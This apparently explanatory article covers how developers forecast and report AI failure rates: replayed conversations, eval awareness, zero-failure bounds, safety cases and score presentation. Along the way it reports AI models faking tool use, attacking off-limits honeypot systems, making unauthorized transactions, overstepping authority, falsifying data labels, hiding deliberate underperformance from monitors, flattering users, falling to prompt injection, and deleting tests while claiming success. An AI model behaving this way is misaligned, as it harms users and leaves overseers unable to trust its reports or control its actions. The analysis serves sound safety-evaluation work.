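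Across 60 forecasts for three updates, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. In the study's figures for GPT-5.4, simulation has a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

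#### The test against last time's rate

Williams and colleagues had stated in advance that simulation would beat this simple forecast for GPT-5.4. They registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. In April, after the release, they replaced these with predictions from an improved simulation, before any of them had looked at the real rates they would use to check the predictions.

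They scored each forecast by

$$-\big(K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the predicted rate, $N$ is the number of real replies in the sample and $K$ is the number that the grader flagged. The score is low when the forecast made the observed count likely, so lower is better.

The prediction failed. Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p=0.66$). Repeating the old rate works well when the rate changes little, and many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. Simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed more. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so it can't use simulation only where it works best.

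The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviors. For fabricated facts, simulation predicted a rate of 127 per 100,000, while the old rate was 268 and the real rate was 322. Simulation would have had the better average without that category. It did best on lying about tools, where it predicted 198, the old rate was 65 and the real rate was 207. Leaving out that category instead would have put simulation's average much further behind the old rate's.

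The researchers had also predicted that simulation would give better forecasts than the challenging-prompt set. To turn test failures into a forecast rate for GPT-5.4, they fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Simulation did better in six of nine categories ($p=0.047$). They don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those forecasts; before it, simulation had done better in eight of the nine categories. A line fitted to only three models is also a weak baseline.

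#### The largest error

One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate, so any difference must come from the simulation. This simulation error was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and have since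 fixed that difference.

Later figures suggest some improvement. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures measure only how faithful the simulation is, so they exclude the error that arises when people use a new model differently from the old one.

#### Rates that move without an update

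The study also tracked weekly rates while the same model was in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's use than it changed from one model to the next. The difference between models was greater only for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI sometimes changed a model's standing instructions while it was in use, so not all of the variation comes from users.

Failure rates in use depend on what people ask as well as on the model. If harassment is 20% less common in the month after an update, the new version may be better, or people may have been asking about other things. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, because these are probably closest to what the new model will receive.

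### Can the model tell a simulation from real use?

Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. They also checked its written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it.

| | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
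| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The model mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The figures remove one reason for doubting the simulated rates, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 behaved worse when it saw no such signs.

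Matching a test to real use is harder with agents, because their work depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In the study, a judge asked to pick the real record from a pair at first chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses.

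Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's output expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed suspicion might explain part of it.

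An improvement can also look much larger on a hard test than in replayed coding work. In another OpenAI test, models faced extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a system outside their assignment. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In the replayed coding work, serious flags fell by about half, and flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. The two tests measure different behavior, but a reader who saw only the hacking results might expect serious misconduct to have disappeared.

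### Who can check the forecasts?

OpenAI's researchers devised this method, chose what to compare it with and tested it on private conversations that outsiders can't examine. They also published the failed prediction, the 21-fold error and the correction that weakened their case, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. But no independent group has repeated the study on the same data.

Grading errors could also go unnoticed, because the forecast and the real rate both come from the same grader. If it missed half of all hateful replies in both the simulation and real use, both rates would be half of what they should be, and the forecast could still look accurate. The study shows how well simulation predicts the grader's later labels, which is narrower than predicting harm.

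To test how well outsiders could make these predictions, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

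Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the grader uses to judge misaligned behavior. Without that reasoning, the average error in those categories was 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, since the conversations came from earlier versions of ChatGPT.

Unlike these outsiders, the shop has its own customers' messages. It could draw 2,000 past requests at random, run both snapshots on them and have a clerk check every request where their answers differ. This would show which snapshot makes fewer mistakes on typical requests, although 2,000 are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000.

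Challenging prompts remain useful for rare failures. OpenAI recommends them for severe but uncommon harm, and says its simulations couldn't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi treats a poor result for gore on the challenging prompts as a sign that something else may be wrong, but cares more about how the model does on real traffic.

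### When tests and users disagree

A worse test score doesn't always mean more failures in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an update from August, describes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm and try to draw out harmful replies. The share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the unacceptable share tripled. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

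Real users may seldom push the model as hard as the simulated ones do. The trial may also have been too small to detect an increase, and OpenAI gives no sample size with the result. It released the model and said it would investigate the disagreement.

#### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version's test results looked good, but it was worse in use because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on April 28.

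Before the release, OpenAI's benchmark results had generally looked good, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

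OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The test used real requests in their real proportions, so weighting wasn't the problem. OpenAI had also trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the model more agreeable. The training and the test therefore had the same weakness. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

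Replaying conversations would have helped only if someone had checked the replies for sycophancy. Random sampling supplies the right mix of requests, but the tester still has to decide what counts as a failure. An open-ended search for new misbehavior may catch some failures the tester didn't think to look for. Williams and colleagues report that their search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is one fairly common behavior, and they already knew about it when they ran the search.

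#### Claude's faulty servers

The quality of a service can also fall when nobody has updated the model. In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts.
- From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
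- From the same day, another change exposed a hidden software bug that could make a model discard the most likely next word.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those had failed because of it, the overall pass rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which a test of 1,000 items can't reliably detect. A routine change on August 29 then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

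The share of people affected was larger than the share of requests usually affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. A failure rate per request doesn't show how unevenly the failures were spread among users.

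Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to continuously test the systems that serve customers. The shop could similarly send a few dozen requests with known answers through its live assistant every day. This would reveal a fault that affects many requests but would usually miss one that affects 0.8% of them, so the clerks' records of customer complaints would still matter.

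## What evidence would show that a model is safe enough?

The psychologist Robert Glaser, in *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes* (1963), called a score criterion-referenced if it compares people with a standard, and norm-referenced if it compares them with each other. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner passes everyone who meets a fixed standard, however well the other candidates drive. A university that ranks 1,000 applicants for 100 places is making a norm-referenced comparison. Glaser pointed out that a teacher who knows only that one student is ahead of another doesn't know how much either can do.

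Comparing two versions of a model shows only how safe the new one is relative to the old one. To call the new version "safe enough", someone has to set a standard it must meet.

### Setting the standard

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to pay refunds without a clerk's approval, and the owner could tolerate one overpayment a year of more than $1,000. At 1,000 requests a day, the assistant handles about 365,000 a year, so the tolerable failure rate is about one in 365,000. This standard specifies the use, the harm, the number of requests and the tolerable failure rate.

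Without these, knowing that a snapshot is safer than the previous one doesn't show that it is safe enough. A snapshot that cuts such overpayments from 40 a year to ten is still far over the limit. Whether a snapshot is safe enough can also depend on how widely it is used. One that makes one large overpayment a year is acceptable to this owner, but a chain that installed it in 100 similar shops would have 100 a year.

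In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra deliberately difficult office tasks, with instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. The rate of unauthorized transactions was 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra. Whether 4.3% is acceptable depends on how often such situations arise in real offices and how much money is at stake.

Longer jobs also give a model more chances to fail. OpenAI tested "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, on sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed. The agents moderately overstepped their authority in 8.6% of sequences with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of sequences with ten. If the risk per task had been constant and independent, the second figure would have been only about 14%, so a failure rate measured on short jobs may understate the risk on long ones.

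### What a test with no failures shows

If a snapshot fails on a share $p$ of requests, its chance of getting through $n$ independent requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate may be zero, but it could also be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that when no failures are observed, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of trials.

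To rule out a rate above one in 365,000, the shop would need about 1.1 million requests without a large overpayment. A single failure would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the shop would need about 1.7 million requests.

A model version's true failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 1.1 million requests. Even if its rate were a tenth of the limit, it would fail the test about 26% of the time.

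The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound. The bound also covers only the kinds of requests in the test, so random samples of real conversations are best. Even these can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues put the lowest rate at which they could detect a new misbehavior at about 0.003%, which is what the rule gives for 100,000 replies.

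### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

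Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, each fix cut a program's failure rate by a factor of about four. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. An update to a language model can also break what used to work, so the old snapshot's record of failure-free tests can't be carried over to the new one.

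Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that a long period without failures, with no other evidence, gives only about even odds of a second period of the same length without one. For separate requests, the calculation is simple. If a tester starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then sees $n$ successes, the probability of $m$ more successes in a row is

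$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If a year's worth of test requests produces no failures, the shop therefore has about a 50% chance of a year without failures. To raise this to 95%, it would need 19 years' worth of flawless test requests, or about seven million. A tester who has good reasons, independent of the test, to expect a low failure rate needs fewer.

Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

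Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure at their target rate is over a million years for software that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for software that receives one input a month.

The refund assistant is closer to this exception than to an aircraft, because the shop could run many copies at once and a program could check the amounts. It would be harder to collect 1.1 million realistic requests that aren't just variations on a few hundred situations.

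A popular chatbot is a much harder case because it handles so many requests. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would require three billion tests without a failure, and a grader that can recognize the failure every time.

### Getting more information from each test

Testers can reduce the number of tests by using stratified sampling, which means dividing requests into kinds and testing each kind separately. Suppose the shop's payment program never refunds more than the customer paid, so only orders over $1,000 can lead to an overpayment of more than $1,000. Suppose also that these orders make up 1% of requests. If the snapshot handles 11,000 of them without such a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.027% for these orders and one in 365,000 for all requests, which meets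 the owner's standard with a hundredth of the tests needed without stratified sampling.

The bound is low mainly because the payment program rules out the failure on the other 99% of requests. Without the program, the shop would also have to test cheap orders very heavily, because even a tiny failure rate on 99% of requests could exceed the limit. If a sale doubles the 1% share of expensive orders, the bound doubles too.

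Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated each request's chance of producing a particular bad output, even when that output never appeared in the test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so testers who can see those probabilities can calculate some of these chances directly.

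Jones and colleagues then looked at how risk grows among the riskiest requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the level of risk that only one request in $n$ reaches. They found that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks roughly as a power of $n$, so it falls by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in $n$.

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 requests:

| Share of requests at or above this risk | Chance of the bad output | Power of ten |
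|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 0.2% | −2.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1.7% | −1.8 |

Each exponent is two thirds of the one above it. A thousand ordinary pass-or-fail tests would probably have shown no failures, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 requests would produce the bad output about once in 60 tries.

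Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error.

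The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest requests, so a few unusual ones can shift the forecast. It also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt to the model. With errors this large, a forecast is more useful for warning of a problem than for ruling one out.

### GPT-6 Astra's honeypot result

On OpenAI's test of extremely difficult hacking problems, Sol attacked an off-limits system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI planted that system as a honeypot containing a shortcut to the answer, after AI agents working on similar problems broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48.2% for Sol instead, and the system card adds 59.6% from an updated version of the test, with Astra at zero in each case.

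The drop is far too large to be luck, so Astra behaved much better than Sol on these problems. Calculating how high Astra's true rate of attacking the honeypot could be requires the number of runs, which OpenAI's description of the test doesn't state. However, OpenAI says that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test. Even one case in fewer than 400 runs would round to 0.3% or more, so there were probably at least 400 runs. By the rule of three, Astra's true rate of attacking the honeypot could then be up to about 0.75%.

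That bound assumes independent runs, but testers usually run each problem several times. If OpenAI ran 20 problems 20 times each, a cautious reader would count 20 trials instead of 400, and the bound would rise to about 14%.

In either case, the bound applies only to problems like these. The test had two kinds of planted system, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Six days later, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

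#### Outside tests that found failures

The UK government's AI Security Institute also gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises. Earlier attempts at each exercise had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

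These results are consistent with the zero on OpenAI's test, because the model faced different temptations in the two tests. But they show that a zero on one test isn't enough to establish that a model will stay within scope in other situations. The wording of the instructions changed the failure rate by a factor of 30, so a safety standard for such an agent should specify how clearly users will state the agent's limits. Astra often considered that the institute's exercises might be simulated, which makes it harder to predict what it would do on real systems.

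Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no failures and might have reported a rate of zero. Apollo doesn't treat the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because it had little time for testing and Astra's outputs often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

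#### Zeros that come with counts

For dots, OpenAI reports several results of zero and says how many trials there were. The upper bounds differ widely:

| Test | Failures | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit changes of permission | 0 | 17 episodes | 16% |
| Misleading hints in the agent's inputs | 0 | 151 tasks | 2.0% |
| Malicious emails, delivered in bulk | 0 | 16,600 emails | 0.02% |
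| | | or 100 runs | 3.0% |
| Malicious emails, refined after each failure | 0 | 2,638 attempts | 0.1% |
| | | or 100 chains of attempts | 3.0% |

OpenAI gives the result for misleading hints as 0.00%, but 151 tasks can't rule out a rate of 2%.

The email tests have two possible bounds because it isn't obvious whether a trial is one email or one run. In the bulk test, each run sent an agent 166 malicious emails and 334 harmless ones. If noticing the first few malicious emails made the agent more careful with the rest, the emails in that run would not be independent. The bound based on 100 runs is safer, but it limits the chance that at least one of the 166 malicious emails in a run succeeds, rather than the chance that any given one does.

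### When attackers can try again

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user's interests. In OpenAI's own tests, the average share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

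If an attacker makes $k$ independent attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Attempts | At the earlier rate (3.77%) | At Astra's rate (0.21%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 88% |

Astra is clearly better, but an agent that would face 1,000 attempts can't rely on this defense alone.

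The table is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the next one, which makes success more likely than the table shows. An attacker who keeps repeating a failed message may never succeed.

Attackers also choose their targets. An average attack success rate of 0.21% could mean that every situation carries a small risk, or that attacks almost always succeed in about one situation in 500. In the second case, random attempts would rarely succeed, but an attacker who found a vulnerable situation could exploit it repeatedly, including against other customers whose agents run the same model.

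The result also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the earlier model GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra and GPT-Red's tests to measure the 99.79%, so Astra may do less well against attackers with a different style.

An outside test supports this concern. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent, the success rates from OpenAI's tests would give about 44% before Astra and 3% with it. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures needn't match, but the improvement on Gray Swan's test was a factor of three instead of 18.

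A tester can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by giving an attacker a fixed number of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. OpenAI scores its adaptive jailbreak test this way. A standard could then require that a model withstand, for example, 100 attempts by an attacker of a stated skill in nearly every scenario. Someone would still have to judge whether real attackers will be that skilled or persistent.

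### Combining evidence in a safety case

When tests alone can't show that a failure is rare enough, engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power combine them with other evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

The shop's safety case would start from the owner's limit of one large overpayment a year. The payment program's code shows that overpayments of more than $1,000 can happen only on expensive orders. Tests show how often the assistant gets those orders wrong. If the tests can't establish a low enough rate, the shop can have a clerk approve every refund on an expensive order. It would then have to show that the assistant is safe enough when used with that approval step.

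Suppose the assistant makes a large overpayment on one in 1,000 expensive orders, and clerks usually miss one error in 20. Multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed overpayment in 20,000 expensive orders, or one in two million requests, which is well within the limit. But orders that are hard for the assistant may also be hard for the clerk. If clerks miss half of the assistant's errors, the rate rises to one in 200,000 requests, and the shop can expect nearly two unnoticed large overpayments a year.

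Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to a popular plan for aircraft software, in which separate teams each wrote a version of the same program and a vote among the versions decided each result. Multiplying their failure rates assumes that the versions fail independently. Testers can't confirm this when failures are extremely rare, for the same reason that they can't measure the rates directly. The shop is better off because it can give its clerks a few hundred of the assistant's actual mistakes and count how many they catch.

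A safeguard can reduce failures about as much as a better model does. In OpenAI's office tasks, the rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra when neither model had instructions on when to ask for approval. Adding the instructions lowered Sol's rate to 7.4%. Astra's rate with the instructions was 4.3%, well above the roughly 1.3% that multiplying the two improvements would predict.

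How much a safeguard adds to the evidence of safety depends on the failure it is meant to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on coding tasks on purpose and hide it, the first layer of its regular monitoring system caught only 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to do this in secret. Monitoring is therefore strong evidence of safety against break-ins but weak evidence against hidden underperformance. A model that can underperform unnoticed could also hide a dangerous ability during safety tests.

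A safety case can also be wrong because its writers overlooked a danger. The people who write it often want to release the product, so an independent reviewer should look for failures the argument leaves out. At the shop, a reviewer might ask whether the assistant could pay the same refund twice, which a limit on each payment wouldn't prevent.

Updating the model affects some parts of the safety argument more than others. When the shop installs a new snapshot, the limit in the payment program still holds, but the shop has to repeat the tests on expensive orders and check whether its clerks can spot the new snapshot's mistakes as well as they spotted the old one's.

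## How should a report present scores that are only comparative?

Most people who rely on test results see only a table in a system card, a one-sentence summary of it, or a news story about that summary. If a developer publishes both versions' scores, these readers may mistake a 20% failure rate on hard prompts for the failure rate in everyday use. If it publishes only the difference, they can't tell whether failures rose slightly or doubled.

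### OpenAI prints full scores with warnings

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns above its table of results on challenging prompts that the error rates don't represent average traffic and that the older models' scores are included only to show relative performance. It gives a similar warning with the tests for users under 18.

The warnings are accurate and placed near the numbers, but some of the wording around them is confusing. OpenAI describes the test conversations as "representative of challenging examples" from real use, then says a few sentences later that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Both statements can be true, but someone skimming the page could remember only the first.

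In the summary at the top of the card, OpenAI says that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It also says there that the requests were challenging, but it doesn't repeat the warning about error rates. "Significantly" could mean either that the improvement is large or that it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI uses the second sense elsewhere in the card, where it describes a decline on hateful images as "not statistically significant". Giving the size of each change and its uncertainty would remove the ambiguity.

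OpenAI's summary also includes bad news. One of its seven points is that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Google DeepMind prints only differences

Google DeepMind reports automated safety results for Gemini 3.7 Flash only as changes from the previous version, such as "+1.17pp" (percentage points) for text safety. The model card omits the starting rates for these tests but gives full scores for capability tests, so a reader can calculate error ratios for coding but not for safety.

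Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for the previous version, uses the same format. These are the changes in both cards, in percentage points:

| Test | 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety (lower is better) | −1.35 | +1.17 |
| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | −5.45 | −0.48 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | 0 | No change |
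| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | −3.31 | −0.47 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.25 | +0.84 |

The sum of the two text safety results, a net improvement of 0.18 points since Gemini 3.5 Flash, may be meaningless because both cards warn that DeepMind has improved its tests and that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. If the multilingual score is a violation rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash must have had a rate of at least 5.45%, because the rate can't fall below zero, but the table doesn't show the actual rate.

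DeepMind describes changes of similar size differently. It says that Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on content safety, where the text result improved by 1.35 points, but that Gemini 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to its own predecessor, although the text result got worse by 1.17 points. Both descriptions may be fair, given what DeepMind found when it reviewed the losses by hand. But it doesn't say whether it reviewed the gains the same way, and if the grader raises many false alarms, some gains may be false too.

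The July card also writes the text result as "−1.35%", though the column heading gives the units as percentage points. A reader who misses the heading could think violations had fallen by about one in 74, when the proportional reduction may have been much larger.

Printing only differences does prevent one mistake. Nobody will read "+1.17pp" as the share of everyday answers in which Gemini breaks a rule.

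### Grades and superlatives

MLCommons, an industry consortium, turns scores into grades. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Four of the five grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of two small, openly available models. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference system gave unacceptable answers to 4% of the prompts:

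| Grade | Unacceptable answers | If the reference rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 12% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 6% to 12% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 2% to 6% |
| Very good | Less than half | Under 2% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers | Under 0.1% |

A buyer can understand "good" more easily than "+1.17pp", but a grade can hide a large improvement and exaggerate a small one. In this example, a chatbot that improves from 5.9% to 2.1% stays at "good", while one that improves from 2.1% to 1.9% moves up to "very good". An unchanged chatbot could also drop from "good" to "fair" if MLCommons adopted a safer reference system. "Excellent" has a fixed limit, but the limit applies to prompts about hazards, so it isn't an absolute rate for everyday use.

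Anthropic often uses superlatives in its summaries. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model its most robustly aligned so far and said it suspected that no other developer had a better-aligned frontier model. These statements rank the model but give no measure of how often it misbehaves.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview shows why a ranking isn't enough. It describes the model as the best-aligned Anthropic had released, and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, and its rare failures can do more damage. A reader who saw only the first statement could easily conclude that the risk had gone down.

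### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes safety results for 78 models. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks". The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

These percentages are probably rates per opportunity to cheat, although they look like absolute rates. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that agents meet "chances like these many times a day", which suggests that every scenario offers an opportunity to cheat. How often a model cheats in use also depends on how often such opportunities arise. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of opportunities and meets ten a day will cheat about once every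 12 or 13 days. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, but if only one real task in 20 offered such an opportunity, it would cheat on about 3% of tasks.

Gray Swan's front page gives no error bars. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, so the standard error is about 1.7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 3.3 points over Opus 5.5 is only about twice that, before allowing for the uncertainty in Astra's own score. This lead might be due to chance, but the gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be.

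The choice of unit can change a reader's impression even more. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people tried to make 26 models break their rules. Of the 5.7 million messages they sent, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Gray Swan publishes both rates. The rate per message describes a single attempt, while the rate per participant is more relevant to a company that expects persistent attackers, since participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average.

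Measuring an absolute rate requires examining real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by deleting a test it couldn't convert and reporting that all the tests were done. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own work, so this rate may not apply to other users. It also can't be compared with Gray Swan's scores, which count cheating per run in constructed scenarios.

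### What medicine has learned about presenting risks

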